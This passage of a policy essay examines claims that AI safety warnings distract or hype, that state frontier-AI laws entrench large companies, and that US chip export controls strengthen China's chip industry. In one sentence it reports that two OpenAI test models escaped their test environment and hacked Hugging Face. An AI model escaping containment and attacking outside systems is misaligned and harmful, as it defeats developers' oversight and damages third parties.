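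| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
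| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction stories crowded out concern about present harms, the last seven effects should be negative. Six are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in Study 2, narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold and did not recur in the larger Study 3, so it may well have been chance. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

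These experiments test for distraction by measuring individuals' opinions shortly after they read a few headlines. They do not show whether companies use warnings as marketing or whether warnings attract investment. Study 2 included a question about the perceived power of AI, which is relevant to the first step of the hype argument, but the article does not discuss the answers.

The experiments also don't settle what happens in institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, treating the study as evidence against distraction among individuals and leaving funding and regulatory attention as open questions. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong,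 instead concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes well beyond what the study measured. A better test would track regulators' agendas and budgets over several years to see whether work on discrimination or privacy shrank as work on catastrophic risk grew.

### Huang's opposite claim

Jensen Huang believes that warnings of doom scare people out of investments that would make AI safer and more useful. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with end-of-the-world stories, according to TechSpot. His claim is a backfire argument in the strict sense, since it implies that people who warn about unsafe AI make AI less safe.

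In March Huang conceded that "Warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). By May he had a different concern, that predictions of disaster would put graduates off becoming software engineers just when the United States needs more of them (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). This argument is more about forecasts of job losses than of extinction, and the harm is a shortage of workers. Huang has a clear commercial interest in making all of these statements, because Nvidia sells more chips when people invest more in AI.

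The evidence on investment does not settle the matter. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings were multiplying. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused this growth, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 moratorium letter, so they have a stake in the question, but their explanation fits the timing. The most systematic data come from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, in which Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk. Shen then tested whether shares more sensitive to each type of news earned different returns. Only the misinformation category showed a reliable effect, of about half a percentage point a month, and peaks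 in that category mostly reflected news about AI laws and policy. Shen could not get a testable measure for the category closest to extinction warnings, which covers the safety and failures of AI systems.

Huang and the critics of hype could both be right if they are describing different audiences. Talk of all-powerful AI might excite an investor and alarm a student choosing a career. Sacks seems to rely on a similar difference. He has accused Anthropic of profiting from fear. He has also linked the public's dislike of AI to a "doomer industrial complex" (Roytburg, 2025). These claims are compatible if fear turns voters against AI while persuading officials to pass rules that Anthropic wants.

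They could also be describing different outcomes. Warnings might increase total spending on AI while reducing the share spent on making it safer. Or they might shrink the whole market while moving customers to whichever company seems most careful. In that case, Anthropic could gain from a warning that costs Nvidia money, because Nvidia sells to the whole industry.

The two sides do contradict each other about whether a warning makes a given group of investors put more or less money into AI companies. To test this, researchers could show professional investors the same description of an AI company, with or without a warning of catastrophe from its founder, and ask how much they would invest. The warning should raise that amount if the hype argument is right and lower it if Huang's is. The researchers could repeat the test with business customers and with students.

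The effect of a warning is hard to isolate outside an experiment, because warnings often coincide with news of more capable models. A resignation such as Coxon's is a more useful case, because he was not launching a product. If his warning promoted AI, AI companies should have gained more value in the following days than similar companies in other industries.

### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the warnings point out that the companies giving them also ask for rules that would burden them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose safety information and protects whistleblowers. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued warnings without supporting the law. Anthropic's support is moderately good evidence against the claim that the warnings are purely marketing, but not against Sacks's view that such rules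 hurt start-ups more than they hurt Anthropic.

Many people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Academics, politicians and members of civil society, as well as executives, signed that year's statement on extinction risk, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Some of those without a product to sell may gain attention or research funding, but they do not profit from AI sales as a chief executive does. Their warnings are therefore stronger evidence of danger than the companies' warnings, even if both promote AI equally well.

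A warning of catastrophe can be true even if a company issues it to sell its products. Proof that such warnings speed up AI development would not refute them either. Someone who accepted that proof might decide to warn legislators in private, or to describe the risks less dramatically, without changing their estimate of the risks.

### Objections from other critics of AI

Some critics of AI companies think their own side relies too much on the idea of hype. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't. They agree that hype is common but object to making it the centre of criticism, and they include "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they object to. Calling something hype is a technical claim about what a tool can do, and they are more concerned with what powerful people use the tool for.

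One of their examples is a company's announcement that AI will replace its staff, which appeals to investors and threatens workers. The threat can hold wages down even if the tool does the job badly, because employers often accept lower quality at a lower price. Proving that the company exaggerated would deter investors but would not protect the workers. Similarly, facial recognition errors that lead to false arrests can make a system more useful for intimidation, since nobody knows whom it will pick out next.

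Blix and Glimmer's objection does not bear on whether extinction warnings attract money. Hanna and Bender could accept most of it, since they too start from harms to workers and to people the police misidentify. It does count against critics who think the argument is over once they have found a sales pitch, because Blix and Glimmer see exposing a lie as the start of the work.

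## The claim that safety rules entrench large companies

David Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses fear to win favourable regulation depends on the broader claim that safety rules entrench large AI companies because compliance costs newcomers relatively more. Venture investors have made this argument against several American bills on advanced AI. It is true of some rules, but whether it is true of a particular law depends on what compliance costs and which companies are exempt.

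### Fixed costs and exemptions

Some costs of obeying a law hardly vary with a company's size. Any company has to pay lawyers to interpret the law, write whatever safety plan it requires and set up a way to report accidents. Suppose that all this costs $4 million a year, and compare three invented companies under two versions of the rule:

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone must comply | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
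|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Challenger | $600 million | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Start-up | $40 million | 10% | 0% |

If everyone must comply, a start-up with a profit margin of 8% starts losing money, while the giant's profits barely change. The exemption gives the start-up an advantage, because its larger competitors must pay to comply and it does not. The exemption does not help the challenger, which still spends 33 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the giant does.

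An exemption also gives companies a reason to stay just below the threshold. At a profit margin of 20%, a company that passes $500 million needs another $20 million in sales to earn back the $4 million cost of compliance, which is a small deterrent for a fast-growing company. If compliance cost $100 million, the challenger would lose 17% of its revenue, and a start-up's investors would worry about the rule years before it applied.

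### Entrenchment and capture

Entrenchment is an effect on the market, and it can happen when nobody wants it. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, has intentionally turned regulation to its own advantage, harming the public. A legislature might entrench large companies by carelessly leaving out an exemption, so evidence of entrenchment cannot establish capture. A company might also lobby for a rule in the hope of driving out its rivals and find that the rule has no such effect, so evidence of its motives cannot establish entrenchment.

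Entrenchment is a backfire in Hirschman's strict sense only if it works against the law's aim. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, a more concentrated industry is a side effect, unless concentration makes catastrophes more likely. But some supporters of these laws also want to restrain powerful companies. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's law, attacked "big tech oligarchs" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. By that standard, a law that strengthened the largest companies would have backfired.

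### From SB 1047 to three state laws

The dispute began with California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The first version let developers avoid the heavier duties by certifying, before training a model, that it would not be extremely dangerous. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected that developers would have to predict the performance of a model that did not yet exist. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), critics also disliked the new liability for harms, a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and a duty on cloud companies to check who their customers were.

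By the time the bill passed, it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on their report and relied mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with that of the weaker California law, but legislators negotiated some stricter measures back in, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. The original bill also covered distilled models, which developers train cheaply on the output of larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed that provision, according to the Center for Data Innovation.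 Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026.

The three laws now have almost the same scope. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
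| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Each law applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties fall only on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group is treated as large.

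The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes more duties on large frontier developers than on smaller ones. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short notice giving details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and refrain from punishing whistleblowers.

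### Andreessen Horowitz's warning

When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players". He added that start-ups could not afford to comply with fifty different state laws. Thomas Woodside, whose organisation Secure AI Project co-sponsored the bill, called such concerns "overblown" (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). He pointed out that training a model large enough for the law to apply costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

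Woodside is right about the direct costs, and judging by the text of SB 53, McCune's warning is mostly wrong about start-ups. Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train one of this size. A start-up that did would already have raised a great deal of money, and would owe the state little more than a notice and incident reports until its revenue passed $500 million.

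The claim is stronger for companies that have just crossed the revenue threshold, like the challenger in the table. The Illinois audit is probably the largest fixed cost in the three laws. An auditor needs technical expertise in frontier safety and must have no financial interest in the developer. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, which suggests high fees. From 2028, a developer that becomes large must engage an auditor within 90 days, possibly in competition with far richer companies. Fines with a fixed ceiling also tend to burden smaller companies more. A fine of $1 million is about eight minutes' revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year, but about fifteen hours' for one earning $600 million.

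McCune's fear of fifty conflicting regimes has not come true for frontier models so far. New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes. Other kinds of AI law could still produce the patchwork he described.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association made the opposite complaint, that SB 53 exempted small developers. In a joint letter, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they argued that small companies can build dangerous models and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size. The safety argument has some force, but removing the exemption would have made the law much more likely to entrench large companies.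 Legislators have to trade one aim against the other, and in SB 53 they chose to protect small companies.

The entrenchment argument may fit other bills better. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes California's AB 412, which would require AI developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. According to Masnick and Mullin in *ab 412*, the group believes that this information often does not exist and that requiring it would lock in the power of the largest companies. Rich companies have an obvious advantage if compliance means tracing millions of works or paying to settle claims over them. The Foundation does not sell AI, so its warning deserves less suspicion than an investor's, though it has its own longstanding views on copyright.

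### Who supported the bills

If the bills were an attempt at capture by large AI companies, one would expect those companies to support them and small ones to resist. The positions they took are more mixed:

| Bill | AI companies | Investors and trade groups |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously in favour after amendments; Elon Musk, who ran xAI, in favour | Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator against |
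| SB 53 | Anthropic and some small firms, such as Elicit, in favour; OpenAI did not endorse it | Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups critical or opposed |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of the version signed | Venture capitalists against, according to the bill's sponsor |
| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | TechNet objected to the audits |

In 2024 most of the large companies opposed the bill that would have bound them most tightly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were seeking regulation to keep out competitors. The small firms that supported SB 53, however, are not typical. Elicit, for example, grew out of a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment, so its support is weak evidence of what the average start-up wanted.

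The large companies later became more favourable to safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, even though it added audits (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Then in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the law's reporting rules did not cover the incident (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, though it defined the relevant incidents narrowly.

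This change would make sense if large companies had discovered that regulation protects them, but also if the bills had become cheaper to obey, or if companies already complying with California's law wanted other states to copy it. OpenAI had a further reason in August, because it had just had an embarrassing accident. Suppose a large company would support an entrenching law with probability 0.6 and a harmless one that is cheap to obey with probability 0.5. Its support would then favour entrenchment by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

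### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks was still advising the White House when he made his accusation on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In the same reply, he called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark called the attack perplexing. According to The Decoder, he said that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard and backed SB 53 only because Congress had not produced one. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, and that openness now might prevent the harsh, reactive regulation that he thought nuclear power had faced.

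The dispute returned in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on Sacks's podcast. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, and Amodei answered in a long post, summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of the computing power needed to train and run models.

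Sacks replied that any regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He said models would wait in line for approval and the United States would fall behind China. This is an argument against licensing, which SB 53 does not require. Amodei's point about exemptions is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 entrenches large companies, but it does not settle whether a licensing agency would. Long delays might hurt a company with one product more than a company with many, and an exemption would help only small companies whose models fell below the threshold.

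Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the rules. Kahn notes that Bloomberg put its annual revenue rate at $65 billion in August 2026. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. SB 53 requires practices that Anthropic had already adopted, such as publishing a safety framework, so the law adds little to its costs. In its letter to the legislature, the company argued that without the law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A law that prevents those cuts benefits companies already paying for such programmes, because their competitors can't save money by cutting them.

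But that benefit mainly disadvantages other large developers, who fall under the same rules. Sacks accuses Anthropic of harming start-ups, but nearly all of them are exempt. Anthropic also accepts burdens, including possible fines and, in Illinois, outside auditors with access to unpublished documents. Anyone can check the exemptions in the statutes without relying on Anthropic or on Sacks, whose fellow venture capitalists have invested in companies that these rules might one day cover.

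### What proof of capture would require

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, thought scholars and commentators were too quick to see capture wherever an industry benefited from a rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they proposed a stricter standard. Someone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. Finally, they should show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

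The report by Newsom's experts is a rough benchmark for the first step in California. It recommended transparency and stressed independent evaluation of developers' safety practices. SB 53 requires much of that transparency, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic's support moved the law away from the public interest. The exemption for smaller companies departs from the experts' advice, but it favours the firms that Anthropic is accused of squeezing out.

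The clearest shift towards industry came in response to the bill's opponents. According to the Assembly committee, legislators addressed opposition concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared medium-sized companies. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for an industry's use of its influence to weaken regulation. The lobbying over SB 53 comes closer to meeting his and Moss's standard than Anthropic's support does, though neither fully meets it. The committee does not show which company secured which change, and reasonable people might think that the original penalties were too high.

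Regulatory capture is therefore an awkward accusation for opponents of regulation to make. Companies can capture a law by strengthening it in ways that hurt their rivals, as Yandle's bootleggers did, or by weakening it. A critic who looks for capture only among a bill's supporters will miss companies that lobby to weaken it.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can entrench large technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It applies to organisations of almost any size that handle the personal data of people in the EU.

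*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. One week after the law took effect, use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that Google lost less than other suppliers and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

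*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen and colleagues, found larger losses among apps. The researchers examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and found that launches of new apps fell by half.

These results show that entrenchment is more than a lobbyist's invention. They do not show that it lasts, because in the first study the overall rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers. They also do not show that the GDPR backfired as a privacy law, since people might have more privacy when fewer suppliers track them, even if Google has a larger share of the remaining market.

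The comparison with SB 53 is imperfect because the GDPR has no general exemption for companies with modest revenue. But the website study also suggests a way that rules could entrench large companies despite such an exemption. Websites chose which suppliers to drop, and they may have trusted large suppliers more to keep them out of legal trouble. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with a published safety framework and, in Illinois, an auditor's report. Small developers might then need to produce the same documents to win customers, even if the law exempted them. Whether this is happening to AI companies is still unknown, but surveys of business customers could help to find out.

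### Weak rules that make AI less safe

A different argument concerns safety itself, and so fits the strict definition of a backfire claim. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) present a model in which one company develops a general-purpose AI system and specialists, such as healthcare or legal firms, adapt it for their own customers. The developer first invests in the system's performance and safety. Each specialist then invests further, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialists or both.

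The danger arises when the regulator sets a low minimum and applies it mainly to the specialists. Suppose, on an invented safety scale, that without regulation the developer would bring a system to 6 and a specialist would raise it to 10. The regulator now requires specialists to reach at least 9. The developer can save money by stopping at 3, because the specialist has to make up the difference to stay in the market. The specialist now has much more to improve, so it stops at the legal minimum. The product ends up at 9, less safe than the 10 it would have reached without the rule.

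Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rules backfire in a broad class of such games, provided that costs are quadratic and that, without regulation, the companies would invest in both safety and performance. Rules backfire only when the minimum they require is no higher than the safety level the market would have reached anyway. This can happen when the rules cover specialists alone or both parties, but never when they cover only the general developer.

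SB 53 places its duties on general developers, so this model gives little reason to expect the law to make AI less safe. However, the model fits SB 53 only loosely, because the law mostly requires disclosure and sets no minimum level of safety. The model gives more reason for concern about laws that regulate only the businesses using AI. It does not address whether safety rules entrench large companies, because it includes only one general developer, with no competitors to exclude.

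In the model, suitable minimum standards for both parties can leave both better off, because each can invest in safety knowing that the other will not simply take advantage of it. Companies may therefore welcome regulation for a reason unrelated to excluding rivals. Anthropic's argument about a level playing field has a similar structure, but it concerns competitors, and the model does not test it.

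### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December 2026, and no published data establish whether it has affected start-ups. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review, says California still has to work out which companies such laws should cover. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, concluded in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency was the right starting point. It would probably have been less favourable if the law were visibly and seriously harming small companies, but its conclusion is a policy judgement and does not measure the law's effect on the market.

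It would be difficult to measure whether SB 53 entrenches large companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in October 2025 that, by outside estimates, only a few models had passed the law's computing threshold, so any direct effect would fall on a handful of companies. The industry might also become more concentrated for other reasons, above all the cost of computing power, so a rise in the largest companies' market share would not by itself show that the law was responsible. The annual reports that SB 53 requires from January 2027 cover safety incidents, whistleblowers' complaints and whether to update the law's definitions, but they do not have to examine competition.

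The state laws could still be used to test the claim if someone collected the right figures. The most useful figures would compare compliance spending at companies with revenue a little above $500 million with spending at the largest companies. Illinois's audits should make part of that cost easier to isolate from 2028, because each large developer will pay an outside firm for a defined piece of work.

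## The claim that export controls build up China's chip industry

State AI laws are too new to have produced much evidence, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. That is long enough to check parts of Jensen Huang's claim that the controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers. These companies are selling more, but it is less clear that the controls caused this. China probably still has less computing power than it would have had without the controls.

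### How the controls have changed

In October 2022 the US government banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. It also restricted sales of the equipment that makes advanced chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire says the goal was to maximise the American advantage in AI by making it harder for China to develop or run models on a large scale. Leading models need enormous numbers of chips for their computing power, or compute, which McGuire regards as the only part of AI in which the United States is clearly ahead.

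Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that it could legally sell to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, and in December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that AI chips need.

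The second Trump administration tightened the controls before it loosened them. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. That summer it let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15% of the proceeds, as an opinion article in the Washington Examiner describes. But Beijing refused to let the chips in. On 8 December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia had to send these chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

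Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In July 2026 a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Beijing began to grant import licences case by case, and the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The remaining option was Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

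On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Huang stepped down that month, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the previous quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Two days later a new US rule took effect. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres abroad, but exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on. The Bureau of Industry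 and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The same announcement commits the United States to promoting American technology worldwide, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it from Chinese customers.

### Huang's market-share argument

At a computing fair in Taipei in May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. He argued that the controls had given Chinese firms a motive to improve, customers who could not easily buy elsewhere, and more support from their government. In 2026 he said Nvidia's share had reached zero.

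Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes much the same argument and predicts that the bans will eventually weaken American leadership in AI. Tech Policy Press points out that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago.

Chinese chipmakers have gained ground. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that they would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Huawei, the largest of them, expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to the opinion newsletter Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*.

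Huang's figure of zero was an exaggeration by the autumn, when Nvidia reported its $2.4 billion of sales. Chinese buyers still wanted the chips they could not legally import. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found projects worth $3.2 billion that relied on restricted Nvidia chips. That figure includes buildings and projects that were still only planned.

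Market share is also a poor measure of whether the controls have strengthened Chinese companies. If Chinese customers buy 95 Nvidia chips and 5 Chinese ones, and a ban then removes the Nvidia chips, the Chinese share rises from 5% to 100% even if Chinese companies still sell only five chips. Huawei's revenue, which grew 60% in a year, is better evidence. But demand for AI chips was growing everywhere, and Nvidia reported that its own revenue rose 103% in the year to October 2026, so the controls may explain little of Huawei's growth.

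### Chip sales, compute and the quality of models

People who disagree about the controls are often talking about different outcomes. Huang mainly talks about Chinese chipmakers' sales. Supporters of the controls care more about how much compute China has in total, and about the quality of the AI models it builds. Controls can increase Chinese chipmakers' sales while reducing China's total compute, as these invented figures show:

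| Compute available to Chinese companies | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| From Chinese chips | 10 units | 30 units |
| From American chips, including smuggled and rented ones | 90 units | 20 units |
| Total | 100 units | 50 units |
| Share from Chinese chips | 10% | 60% |

In this example, Chinese chipmakers sell three times as much, but Chinese AI companies have half as much compute. The quality of the companies' models might fall by much less than half, because developers who are short of chips have a reason to use them more efficiently. The developers may also train their models on answers from American models.

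If the aim is to preserve an American lead in AI, the controls backfire in Hirschman's strict sense only if China ends up with more compute or better models than it would have had without them. Higher sales by Huawei are not enough. In the example, compute from Chinese chips would have to grow from 30 units to more than 80 for the total to exceed 100, and by then the total without controls would probably have grown too.

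The controls could still backfire by helping China build an industry that eventually overtakes the American one. Their supporters can answer that a delay is valuable in itself. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Wired-Gov, 2026), an expert comment, describes the policy as an attempt to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time. It expresses doubt that controls on chips and hardware alone can keep China from developing advanced AI. Even if they can't, a delay of a few years might be worthwhile if those years turn out to be decisive.

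### The Council on Foreign Relations estimates

McGuire wrote his analysis to oppose the sale of H200s. The administration had approved them partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, and McGuire argues that Huawei is actually falling further behind. He took the performance of each company's future chips from its published plans and multiplied it by estimates of how many chips the company would make. His main scenario for Huawei uses the higher public estimates of its production, and his high scenario doubles them:

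| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's AI chips, main scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's AI chips, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high scenario | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though it makes five times as many chips, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reaches a similar conclusion, putting Huawei's output of its newest chips at 750,000 in a year, or less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce.

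McGuire also estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far lower. Even at an assumed price of $20,000 a chip, which is probably too low, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 chips, or 4% of three million.

His production estimates are plausible, but they do not refute Huang's claim that Huawei is stronger than it would have been without the controls. They measure only how far Huawei is behind Nvidia. A company can grow fivefold in two years and still be a small fraction of Nvidia's size, so both men could be right.

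McGuire's evidence also supports controls on equipment more than controls on chips. Huawei's main problem is that its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, can't get the tools for more advanced production. A government could withhold those tools and still sell China finished chips. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, recommends something close to this. It praises the equipment restrictions that the United States coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands, but says broad chip bans are hastening China's rise.

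McGuire's answer is good for the next few years. If Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, it will sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is allowed to compete, so a ban brings it few extra sales. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Huawei and its suppliers can invest more confidently when they expect customers to have no alternative, and programmers who have adapted their software to Huawei's chips may not want to switch back.

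Later events also weakened McGuire's reading of Chinese policy. He thought Beijing had "almost certainly" refused H20s as a negotiating tactic to get better chips from Washington. Washington then offered H200s, and Beijing refused most of those too. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing may have been holding out for even better chips, but Feldgoise's explanation now seems more likely.

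### How far behind Chinese models are

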